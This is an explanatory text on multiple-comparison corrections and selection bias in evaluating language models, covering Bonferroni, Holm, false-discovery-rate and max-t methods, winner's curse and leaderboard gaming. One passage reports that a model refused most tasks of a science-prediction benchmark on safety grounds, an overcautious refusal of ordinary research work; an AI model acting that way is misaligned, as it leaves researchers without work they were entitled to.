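The order of "some" and "every" in the claim also matters. To claim that every metric has some prompt that exceeds its threshold, the company would compare the smallest p-value in each column with the same level of 0.01. That claim could be true because of four different prompts, none of which meets all the requirements, so it would be useless to a hospital that has to choose one prompt.

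Spotify, the music streaming company, combines the two claims differently. It runs A/B tests, experiments that show each user one of two versions of a product at random. Its *success metrics*, such as minutes of music played, are the ones a change is meant to improve. Its *guardrail metrics*, such as minutes of podcasts played, must not fall by more than a fixed margin. The core of its rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, is to release a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and the tests on all guardrail metrics succeed. Under this rule, each success metric is therefore tested at a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of success metrics, and each guardrail metric at the full 0.05.

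Spotify's complete rule also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check on the experiment itself fails. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule with five success metrics and five guardrails. In the case where the change had no effect, the success metrics were independent, and the guardrails were closely correlated, uncorrected tests led to a release 11.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for their corrected design.

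They then simulated a useful change that did no harm, with all metrics independent. Splitting the significance level across all ten tests, as if every metric were another chance to succeed, led to a release only 32% of the time. Their design led to a release 86% of the time, mostly because it used larger samples to give each test more power. They also note that experimenters hesitate to include some guardrails because those metrics need large samples. If a company still uses those metrics in its decision, leaving them out of the tests hides the risk without reducing it.

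### Do separate claims need a correction?

Many papers put a star next to each significant cell in a table of results and make no combined claim. A reader could take each star as a separate claim, for example that prompt C exceeds the threshold for urgent messages. In the grid above, 13 of the 20 cells have a p-value below 0.05.

Researchers can protect the whole list by controlling one of two error rates. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of any false positive in the list to at most 5%, and doing so by dividing the significance level by 20 leaves three cells significant. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, leaves ten under a standard procedure. The family-wise rate suits a list in which one wrong entry would do damage, while the false discovery rate is enough for a shortlist of prompts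 to test again.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that separate claims need no correction. In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics, and finds a significant one only for biology. The claim about biology rests on a single test. If there were no true difference in biology, that test would produce a false positive 5% of the time, however many other subjects the researcher had tested. With 20 independent tests and no true effects, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%, but Rubin points out that this is not the probability of wrongly rejecting any particular hypothesis. Correcting for the number of tests also makes real effects harder to detect.

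The proof for the divided level holds whichever cells have a true excess, so a company can name every cell with a p-value below 0.0025 and have at most a 5% chance of naming a wrong one. Rubin therefore goes too far in adding that a researcher who divides the level may claim only that at least one subject shows a difference, without naming which. Rubin's argument is stronger on who needs the 5% guarantee.

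Suppose 100 companies each test a grid of 20 independent cells, and no prompt exceeds any threshold. About 100 of their 2,000 tests will be false positives, which is 5%, as Rubin maintains. But about 64 of the companies will have at least one significant cell, and if each announces one in a press release, all 64 press releases will be false. Readers act on the results that companies highlight, and the 5% rate doesn't measure how often those are false.

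The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a view of this kind, which Rubin (2026) contrasts with his own in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. Suppose a researcher tests 20 hypotheses, finds that only the thirteenth is significant and reports only that one. Mayo counts the whole search as the test procedure, so its error rate was up to 64%. Rubin holds that the error rate depends on the published claim, which involves one hypothesis and one test. He accepts that hiding the other 19 results can mislead readers, but he thinks this is because evidence is missing, not because the test's error rate changed.

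The disagreement matters less once it is clear why the reader is looking at a particular cell. A clinic that already uses prompt D and has only Spanish-speaking patients would look at the same single cell of the grid whatever the results, so the uncorrected 5% is right for it. Someone who reads about prompt C in a press release is looking at a cell that was chosen for its result, so the uncorrected p-value is misleading for that reader.

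Rubin's criteria also call for a correction more often than it may seem. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023), he accepts that a researcher who would reject a joint hypothesis after any one significant result among 100 must correct for all 100. He considers such claims uncommon, but they probably aren't in papers on learning systems. If researchers report in the abstract that a new system exceeds the baseline, and would have reported the same thing after a significant result on any one of their benchmarks, they are claiming only that it exceeds the baseline on at least one.

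The FDA handles multiple testing partly by limiting what companies may highlight. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. A drug's label can include descriptive results from outside the planned tests, but not in a way that implies a rigorous statistical conclusion.

Corrections can't cover every test, either. Niehaus and colleagues point out that the FDA has a close to 100% chance of at least one false positive across all its decisions. If it controlled the family-wise error rate over all of them, it would almost never approve a drug. They suggest starting from the decision that the tests inform. Approving a drug for women and approving it for men are separate decisions, and evidence that it benefits men doesn't justify approving it for women. In the company's grid, a hospital that will buy one program makes one decision,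 and all five prompts belong to the same family because any of them could lead to the purchase.

Recent papers that do correct for multiple comparisons tend to count every comparison they could have reported as a main result. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, ranks nine models by accuracy on a general-knowledge test. It highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because it is an error to leave out comparisons that one has made. With this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points.

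*MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems and reports only the seven comparisons with the base model, but corrects for all 28 pairs. The number of comparisons corrected for therefore doesn't depend on which systems perform best, but the tests are more conservative than if the researchers had committed in advance to comparing only a few finalists with the base model.

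Such a commitment is easier to make when the researchers know what they want to show. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about time series against ten other models. It names ten comparisons, all on questions that involve several series, as its primary family and corrects only those. All ten remain significant after correction, and the largest corrected p-value is about 10⁻⁹. The paper treats the other comparisons as secondary and reports each difference with an uncorrected 95% interval. Readers can use one of these intervals if they already had a reason to look at that comparison, but they shouldn't treat an interval that happens to exclude zero as equal to a result from the primary family.

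## How do the corrections work, and which one fits?

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest of several, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure often finds more, but gives a weaker guarantee.

A table of p-values from Koa and colleagues shows how much the choice of correction can matter. They asked finance professionals to rate their share-price forecaster's written explanations of its predictions, along with explanations from two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek R1. The professionals rated clarity, depth, accuracy, coherence, relevance and overall quality. For each criterion, Koa and colleagues ran paired t-tests between the systems, without a correction. A paired t-test takes the difference between two systems' ratings in each pair and tests whether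 the average difference is zero. This is a t-test against a threshold of zero, so the corrections apply unchanged.

Twelve of the p-values come from comparing the new system with one of the two rivals, and 11 of them are below 0.05. Eight are below 0.00004 and remain significant under every correction discussed here. The table shows the other four, with the level each must meet.

| Rank by p-value | Comparison | p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level | Benjamini–Hochberg level |
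|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Clarity, against DeepSeek R1 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | Coherence, against DeepSeek R1 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | Coherence, against GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0280 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | Clarity, against GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0765 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

### Bonferroni and Holm

With m = 12 tests, the Bonferroni level α/m is 0.0042, and ten of the 12 results pass.

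Sture Holm published his method in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, so that the k-th smallest has to meet

α / (m − k + 1).

Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its level, and neither that result nor any later one is significant. In the table, it stops at rank 11, because 0.0280 is above 0.0250, so it also leaves ten significant results.

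The levels can rise without extra false positives because each rejection leaves fewer hypotheses that could still produce one. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, and the method rejects at least one of these. All rejections before the first wrong one were correct, so there were at most m − m₀ of them. At least m₀ hypotheses therefore remained when the method made its first wrong rejection, so the p-value it rejected was at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀, which is α.

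This proof doesn't need independent tests, and it holds whichever null hypotheses are true, so it establishes *strong* control of the family-wise error rate. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* explains that *weak* control covers only the case in which every null hypothesis is true. A company that wants to name particular prompts needs strong control, because some of its prompts probably do exceed some thresholds.

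None of Holm's levels is below α/m, so the method always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni. This can change a study's result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of evaluation with grading rubrics, tests seven candidate decision rules against a tolerated loss of 2.5%. The rule with the largest p-value, 0.0397, fails under Bonferroni, which requires 0.0071. Under Holm's method, the other six rules have already passed, so this one only has to meet 0.05, and the study's selection procedure then chooses it.

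Software often reports *adjusted p-values*, which the reader compares directly with 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by m. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match it. For coherence against GPT-4.1 mini, the adjusted value is 0.336 with Bonferroni and 0.056 with Holm. The raising step can produce ties. In the ranking of nine language models in *evalci*, the three gaps that fail the test all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although their raw p-values differ.

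Bonferroni's one advantage over Holm's method is that it gives simple lower confidence bounds that are all correct together at least 95% of the time. Holm's method has no equally simple set of bounds to match its test results. With 20 tests of five runs each, the Bonferroni bound lies 5.60 standard errors below the average, compared with 2.13 without the correction. The rival program's bound would fall from 0.8002 to 0.758.

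### Controlling the share of false positives

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed their procedure in 1995. It also sorts the p-values, but it looks for the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most

k × α / m.

That result and every result with a smaller p-value are significant. In the table, rank 12 fails and rank 11 passes, so the procedure keeps 11 results, one more than Holm's method.

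The formula comes from estimating how many false positives would pass a cut-off. If none of the 12 comparisons reflected a real difference, 12 × 0.028 = 0.34 results would pass a cut-off of 0.028 on average. In fact 11 pass, so the estimated share of false positives among them is at most 0.34/11, or about 3%, which is below 5%.

The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that it also does so under certain kinds of positive dependence. The rate is an average over many repetitions of a study, so the share of false discoveries in one study can be much higher. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026), an introductory text, also covers stricter methods that limit the chance of this share exceeding a chosen value.

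A more practical problem is that the guarantee covers the list as a whole, not each entry. Koa and colleagues' ten strongest results allow a weak eleventh to pass, because the level at rank 11 is 0.0458, almost as lenient as no correction. A company could exploit this by adding tests that are certain to succeed. So the procedure supports the claim that most of the 11 results are real, but it adds very little support for the claim that the new system is more coherent than GPT-4.1 mini.

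For tests with any kind of dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each level further by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is 3.10 for 12 tests. The level at rank 11 drops to 0.0148, and ten results remain. This version is safe when metrics pull against each other, as the shares of urgent and routine messages that a program handles correctly often do. But it can be so strict that it has no benefit. In the company's grid of 20 p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg finds ten significant cells and Benjamini–Yekutieli finds three. Holm's method finds the same three and gives the stronger guarantee. Benjamini–Yekutieli can do better in long lists with many real effects.

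The grid also shows how both false-discovery procedures can count a p-value as significant even when it is above its own level. The smallest p-value, 0.0008, is above its Benjamini–Yekutieli level of 0.0007, but it still counts as significant because the third smallest, 0.0020, is just below its level of 0.0021.

### Twelve tests or eighteen?

Koa and colleagues' table has six more p-values, from comparisons between the two rivals, and two of them are below 0.05. Adding these six tests to the family changes some of the results.

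| Procedure | Family of 12: significant results for the new system | Family of 18: significant results for the new system | Family of 18: significant differences between the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Bonferroni | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Holm | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11 | 11 | 2 |

With 18 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.05/18 = 0.0028, and the coherence comparison with DeepSeek R1 is no longer significant. It remains significant under Holm's method, because the nine results with smaller p-values have already passed and its own p-value is below the rank 10 level of 0.05/9 = 0.0056.

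For a claim about the new system, the right family is the 12 tests that compare it with its two rivals on six criteria, since a difference between the rivals couldn't support that claim. Koa and colleagues report that their system's lead is significant on every criterion except clarity. With Holm's method, its lead over DeepSeek R1 is significant on all six criteria, but its lead over GPT-4.1 mini is not significant on clarity or coherence.

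Researchers can also split their tests into several families and correct each one separately. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares ways of giving a language model feedback on code, and applies Holm's method to each experiment and outcome on its own. Three of its experiments have families of 10, 15 and 5 tests. Each family has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false positive across the three can reach 15%. Separate families are fine for a reader who cares about one experiment, but not for a summary that highlights the best result from all three.

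### Using the correlation between metrics

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative for comparing systems on the same test items, because those comparisons are strongly dependent. At moderate correlations, Bonferroni is only slightly conservative. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. Without correction, the six comparisons gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. Bonferroni reduced the 19.2% to 4.2%, close to its 5% limit.

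The more correlated the metrics are, the more statistical power Bonferroni wastes. Four perfectly correlated metrics amount to one test, but with five runs Bonferroni would still raise the critical value of t from 2.13 to 3.50.

The *maximum-t method*, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described in 1993, works out how large the largest of several t-statistics tends to be when no true average exceeds its threshold. It resamples whole runs, which preserves the correlation between metrics. With one prompt, four metrics and five runs, it could work as follows:

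1. Compute the t-statistic for each metric.
2. Give each run a plus or minus sign and apply it to that run's distances from all four thresholds.
3. Recompute the four t-statistics and record the largest. Repeat this for all 32 patterns of signs.
4. For each metric, take the share of patterns in which the largest t is at least as high as the metric's observed t. This share is its adjusted p-value.

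*ATHOS* (2026) uses a step-down version to test treatments in overlapping groups of patients. Once the strongest result has passed, this version removes it and repeats the calculation for the rest, much as Holm's method does.

Suppose every run is above the threshold on all four metrics. Changing any sign lowers all four t-statistics, so the original pattern is the only one of the 32 that reaches the highest observed t. The strongest metric therefore has an adjusted p-value of 1/32 = 0.031 and passes. The same argument applies to the other three in turn, so all four pass.

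With separate sign-flip tests, no metric could pass after a Bonferroni correction, because the smallest possible p-value is also 0.031 and the level is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* describes the same problem for rank-based tests, where very small samples can make it impossible to reject anything. Permutation tests, which reshuffle the data instead of flipping signs, can have this problem too. With ten tests and 120 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/120 = 0.0083, but Holm's method requires 0.005 or less for its first rejection. The maximum-t method needs far fewer permutations. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) notes that 1/α permutations, or 20 at the 5% level, are enough for it to have some power.

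The method's calculation assumes that no metric exceeds its threshold. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a study of how to audit language models for failures, points out that strong control needs further conditions, for example that a real effect on one metric doesn't change the null distribution for the others. Sign flips meet this condition if the runs' scores on all the metrics are jointly symmetric around their true averages. The method also needs the individual scores, so a reader can't apply it to a published table of p-values like Koa and colleagues'.

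### What a correction costs with few runs

Corrections raise the critical value most when there are few runs, because Student's distribution then has fat tails. The table compares a single one-tailed test with a test in a family of 20 at the Bonferroni level of 0.0025, which is also the first level in Holm's method. As before, s is the standard deviation of the observed scores and σ is the true standard deviation.

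| Runs | Critical t at 0.05 | Critical t at 0.05/20 | Lead needed at 0.05/20 | True excess that the test detects 80% of the time at 0.05/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 14.1 | 8.1 s | 10σ |
| 5 | 2.13 | 5.6 | 2.5 s | 3.2σ |
| 10 | 1.83 | 3.7 | 1.2 s | 1.5σ |

If the hospital's requirement is 0.80 and σ is 0.016, a program tested with three runs would need a true average of about 0.97 to have an 80% chance of passing. With five runs, it would need about 0.85, and with ten about 0.82.

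A few more runs remove most of this penalty. Seven runs at the corrected level can detect a smaller excess than three runs without a correction, and 11 corrected runs do about as well as five uncorrected ones. The company can also test fewer prompts, with more runs for each. Testing five prompts with five runs each takes 25 runs. If any one of the prompts may win, the level is 0.01, and a prompt's average must exceed each threshold by 1.68 s. Testing two prompts with 12 runs each takes 24 runs and reduces the required excess to 0.64 s.

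With thousands of questions instead of a few runs, the t and normal curves are nearly the same, so correcting for multiple comparisons raises the critical value much less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Correcting for all 40 with Bonferroni raises the two-tailed critical value from 1.96 to 3.23, which multiplies the number of questions needed for 80% power by 2.11. Among the ten pairs whose accuracies differ by 2 to 5 percentage points, the number with too few questions rises from four to six.

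### How recent papers choose

Holm's method is a common choice in recent evaluations of language models. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how real laboratory experiments would rank on a measured outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. They tested 13 configurations on 100 public tasks and compared all 78 pairs. After Holm's correction, 17 pairs differed significantly.

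They also calculated how much the correction increases the smallest difference that a comparison can detect with 80% power. This difference is a multiplier times the standard error. The multiplier is 2.80 for a single test at the 5% level and 4.26 at 0.05/78, the strictest level in Holm's method. At that level, the detectable differences range from 0.115 to 0.266, depending on the pair. The six best configurations are all within 0.085 of each other, so this experiment could not reliably separate them. Tu and colleagues therefore describe two groups and leave the order within each group open. Holm's method raises the level only slightly here, because most of the tests are not significant. After 17 significant results, the level is only 0.05/61 and the multiplier is still 4.19.

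Tu and colleagues also ran 13 one-tailed tests against chance, one per configuration, on 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. Twelve pass after Holm's correction. One of these is Claude Opus 5.5, which has scores on three tasks because it refused most of the others on safety grounds. Its p-value is the second largest of the 13, so Holm's method only doubled it, from about 0.022 to 0.045. Bonferroni would have multiplied it by 13, to 0.29. The result is valid as one of the 12 that pass, but it rests on only three tasks, and the 95% interval for the model's average runs from −0.286 to 0.927.

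Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, measured whether language models act on needs that users imply but don't state. To find out whether the benchmark's three parts measure anything new, they calculated the 36 pairwise correlations among those parts and six standard benchmarks across 16 models. Without a correction, 33 are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all 33, but Holm's method keeps 26.

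Three of recovery's six correlations with the standard benchmarks are significant before correction, and none are after Holm's. This is weak statistical support for Harfi and colleagues' claim that recovery contributes a different signal, because the correction makes the test stricter without making the correlations smaller. At the step where Holm's method stopped, a correlation had to exceed about 0.65 to be significant with 16 models, and recovery's correlations average 0.51. A direct comparison in the same paper is better evidence. The standard benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.83 on average, and the 95% interval for the gap between that average and recovery's runs from 0.08 to 0.57.

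Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, describe IBM Research software for comparing many configurations on many metrics and datasets. Its default correction is Holm–Šidák, which replaces α/m with the slightly higher level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) at each step of Holm's method. They state that it controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. The Šidák level assumes independent or positively dependent tests, but the mistake is harmless. With α = 5% and 20 tests, the level is 0.00256 instead of 0.0025, and the error rate can't exceed 5.12%.

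The software also reduces the number of tests. If all metrics score the same items, it puts them on a common scale and averages them, so each pair of systems needs one test instead of several. If the datasets differ, it combines their p-values using the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest value. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.004. A significant combined result shows only that two systems differ on at least one dataset. On a code-completion benchmark with four programming languages, Ackerman and colleagues found significant differences between all pairs of 15 systems, but the higher-ranked system in each pair isn't necessarily better in every language.

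The software's ranking option sorts systems by their observed scores and, unless the user compares all pairs, runs one-tailed tests in that order. Ackerman and colleagues themselves warn that ordering systems after looking at their scores invalidates the p-values.

In some papers the choice of correction makes no difference. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of training language models with 21 paired t-tests, and every p-value is below 0.0001, well under the Bonferroni level of 0.0024. The paper also claims an improvement on all 21 combinations of model and dataset at once. That claim needs no correction because it requires every test to be significant.

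A correction also doesn't remove differences that are real but too small to matter. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a language model's internal states. They ran each setup 100 times, so even a tiny advantage over a control with shuffled labels could be statistically significant. They therefore required both a significant Welch's t-test after Holm's correction and an accuracy at least 5% above the control. They chose 5% after seeing that classifiers with no grammatical information deviated from the control by at most 2.6%.

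### Which procedure for which claim

The table applies the procedures to the company's grid of five prompts and four metrics.

| What the company wants to say | Procedure | Result in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt D, chosen beforehand, meets all four requirements | No correction | D passes |
| At least one prompt meets all four requirements | Holm's method on each prompt's largest p-value | Only B passes |
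| Each cell on this list exceeds its threshold | Holm's method on all 20 p-values | 3 cells |
| The true averages are at least this high, for all 20 cells together | Bonferroni lower bounds | 5.60 standard errors below each average |
| Most of the cells on this list exceed their thresholds, and we will test them again | Benjamini–Hochberg | 10 cells |

If the company has every run's scores and its metrics are strongly correlated, it can use the step-down maximum-t method instead of Holm's for the list of cells. Holm's method is the better default for small families because it needs only the p-values and works under any dependence between them. There is no good reason to use Bonferroni if the company needs only verdicts.

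The company has to choose the procedure and the family of comparisons before it sees the p-values. Otherwise it could pick whichever combination gives the most successes. For Koa and colleagues' 12 comparisons, the count ranges from 9 to 11 depending on the combination.

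## What if the configuration was picked because it scored well?

If developers try ten prompts, keep the one with the highest score, and run a t-test on its scores, the p-value will be too small because the same scores were used to choose the prompt. A correction depends on the number of tests, and many developers would count only one here because the paper reports a single p-value.

### How much better the winner looks

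Suppose ten configurations of a coding agent are all equally good, and the developers run each one once. The scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is typical of such agents. The highest of the ten scores is almost always above the true average that all ten share. For k configurations and a standard deviation of σ, it is too high on average by

σ × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx,

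where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The formula weights each possible score x by the chance that one of the k configurations gets it and the other k − 1 score lower. With ten configurations the integral is 1.54, so the winner looks 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points better than it is.

| Equally good configurations | Integral | Bias with one run each | Bias with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
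| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, credits Smith and Winkler with describing it in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse". The study also distinguishes the bias from *regret*, the loss from picking a configuration that isn't the best.

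Picking the highest scorer is still sensible, even though its score exaggerates the improvement. Suppose the true averages of the ten configurations also differ, with a standard deviation of τ. On average, a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the group is then real. If τ and σ are both 1.5 points, the winner's expected lead over the average configuration is 3.3 points, of which 1.6 are real. If τ is only 0.5 points, the expected lead is 2.4 points, of which 0.2 are real.

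### Why a single test can fail 31% of the time

Suppose all ten configurations are exactly at the threshold, and the developers know that the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A single run then needs to score 2.5 points above the threshold to pass a one-tailed test at the 5% level. A configuration named in advance passes 5% of the time, but the best of ten passes 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of the time. If the developers instead run each configuration five times, pick the one with the highest average and apply a t-test to its five scores, the false positive rate is 31%.

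Error bars have the same problem. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for such cases, explains that developers are most likely to select a configuration when its score is unusually high, so an interval designed for a configuration chosen in advance contains the true average less often than it should. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good configurations, the usual 95% interval contains the true average only 78% of the time.

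Rubin argues that a search doesn't change the error rate of the published claim, just as looking through 20 athletes' drug tests for a positive result doesn't make the test less accurate for the athlete who tested positive.

The analogy also shows why that accuracy is not enough. If none of the 20 athletes took drugs and the test wrongly accuses 5% of clean athletes, the search will still accuse at least one athlete 64% of the time. A hospital that buys whichever prompt wins is like a sports body that suspends whoever tests positive. Because its purchase depends on the search, it needs the error rate for the whole search.

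### Best seeds and tuned test sets

Developers can also select among runs of a single configuration. Koa and colleagues kept the best of their share-price forecaster's ten runs for all later evaluations. That run's error was 1.24 standard deviations below the mean of the ten. On average, the best of ten runs is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so luck alone would usually produce a run at least as good. Choosing a seed is fine if developers choose it on one set of data and report its score on another.

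Tuning on the test set works the same way, except that nobody counts the candidates. Each time a developer rewords the prompt after seeing the test score, the new prompt is another candidate. Automatic methods for improving agents repeat this process, keeping a change whenever the score goes up. Zeng and colleagues followed two such methods on Terminal-Bench through eight runs each. By the methods' own scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers scored every saved version again, eight times per task instead of once, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. In a separate experiment, selecting by one score did about as well as chance, picking the better of two candidate changes 49.7% of the time.

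The same study shows how to allow for the bias. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate "skills" (written instructions for the agent) and estimated how well the best one would do on each task. The success rate rose from 49.2% for a random skill to 61.8% for the best of 100. They then calculated what the best-of-100 rate would have been if all the skills were equally good, and the observed rate was only about 3.3 points higher.

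Another of their figures lacks this comparison. The best single skill solved 57.5% of attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. But each skill had only 160 attempts, so the best of 100 equally good skills could lead the average by up to about 10 points through luck.

Test data can also leak into training by accident. SMOTE, a popular method for data in which one class is rare, adds artificial examples of that class, each placed between two real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 300 applications and estimated that 37% of applications add the artificial examples before they split the data into training and test parts. Some training examples then come partly from test examples, so the test score no longer measures performance on new data. The review also found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original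 in 79% of the decided comparisons in their developers' own papers. Independent studies find that the gains shrink against strong competitors, and selection is one likely reason.

### Adding runs until the test passes

A team can also keep one configuration and choose when to stop adding runs. If it tests after every few runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it is picking a favourable moment. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of such repeated testing in 1969 for two-tailed tests at the 5% level, with a known spread and equal batches of data.

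| Times the team checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of checks, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. The average of the runs converges to the true value, but the lead needed for significance shrinks too, and the average keeps reaching it now and then.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that no correction can repair this afterwards, because a team that would have continued until it succeeded has no fixed number of tests to correct for. Planning the checks in advance solves the problem, and clinical trials do this by using a stricter significance level at each interim analysis. For example, five equally spaced checks at a level of 0.0158 each keep the total false positive rate at 5%.

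### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards let many teams choose configurations by their scores on the same test data. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that lets a competitor climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers. A competitor submits 400 sets of random guesses and keeps the roughly 200 that score above 50%, which average about 51.3%. The competitor answers every question with the majority vote of those 200 sets, which is right about 64% of the time on these questions and 50% on any others.

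Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A competitor who submits random guesses therefore learns almost nothing. Reusing test data may do less damage in practice than the attack suggests. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test data.

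A well-known recent dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where people write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model there and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's published model entered the ranking in second place. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

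They tested the effect by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. They reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

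LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes in its own simulation. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company could test private versions. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

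LMArena is right about the last point and about the 100-point figure. But overlapping intervals don't support its case, because a company that picks the best of many versions benefits from the same luck that separates two identical copies. The copies had intervals of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good versions would look about 20 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes each, the gain would be smaller, in line with LMArena's 11 points. Either gain would be enough to pass several models where scores are close.

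LMArena also said that the bias disappears as people cast new votes after release. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena now marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. This helps, but if the earlier votes still count, 2,000 new votes on top of 3,000 old ones remove only 40% of the bias. Dropping the earlier votes would remove all of it at once. The developer and blogger Simon Willison thought LMArena's initial response missed the main issue, that companies could hide the scores of all their other versions.

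The top score on a leaderboard is biased upward, even when all the scores are reported honestly. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias on 14 benchmarks. It drew many random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. It then rescaled this gap to the full number of tasks. The estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

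On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the two leaders in a February 2026 snapshot each scored 79.2%. Correcting for the bias from picking the top scorer lowered this to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction predicted most of the fall, with an error of 0.73 points. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

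A reader who doesn't know how many versions a company tried can work out how many it would take to undermine the claim. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, did this for 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even if its developers had tried only one version. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, a p-value of 0.0045. Dividing 0.05 by 0.0045 gives 11, so under a Bonferroni correction the lead stays significant if its developers tried up to 11 versions.

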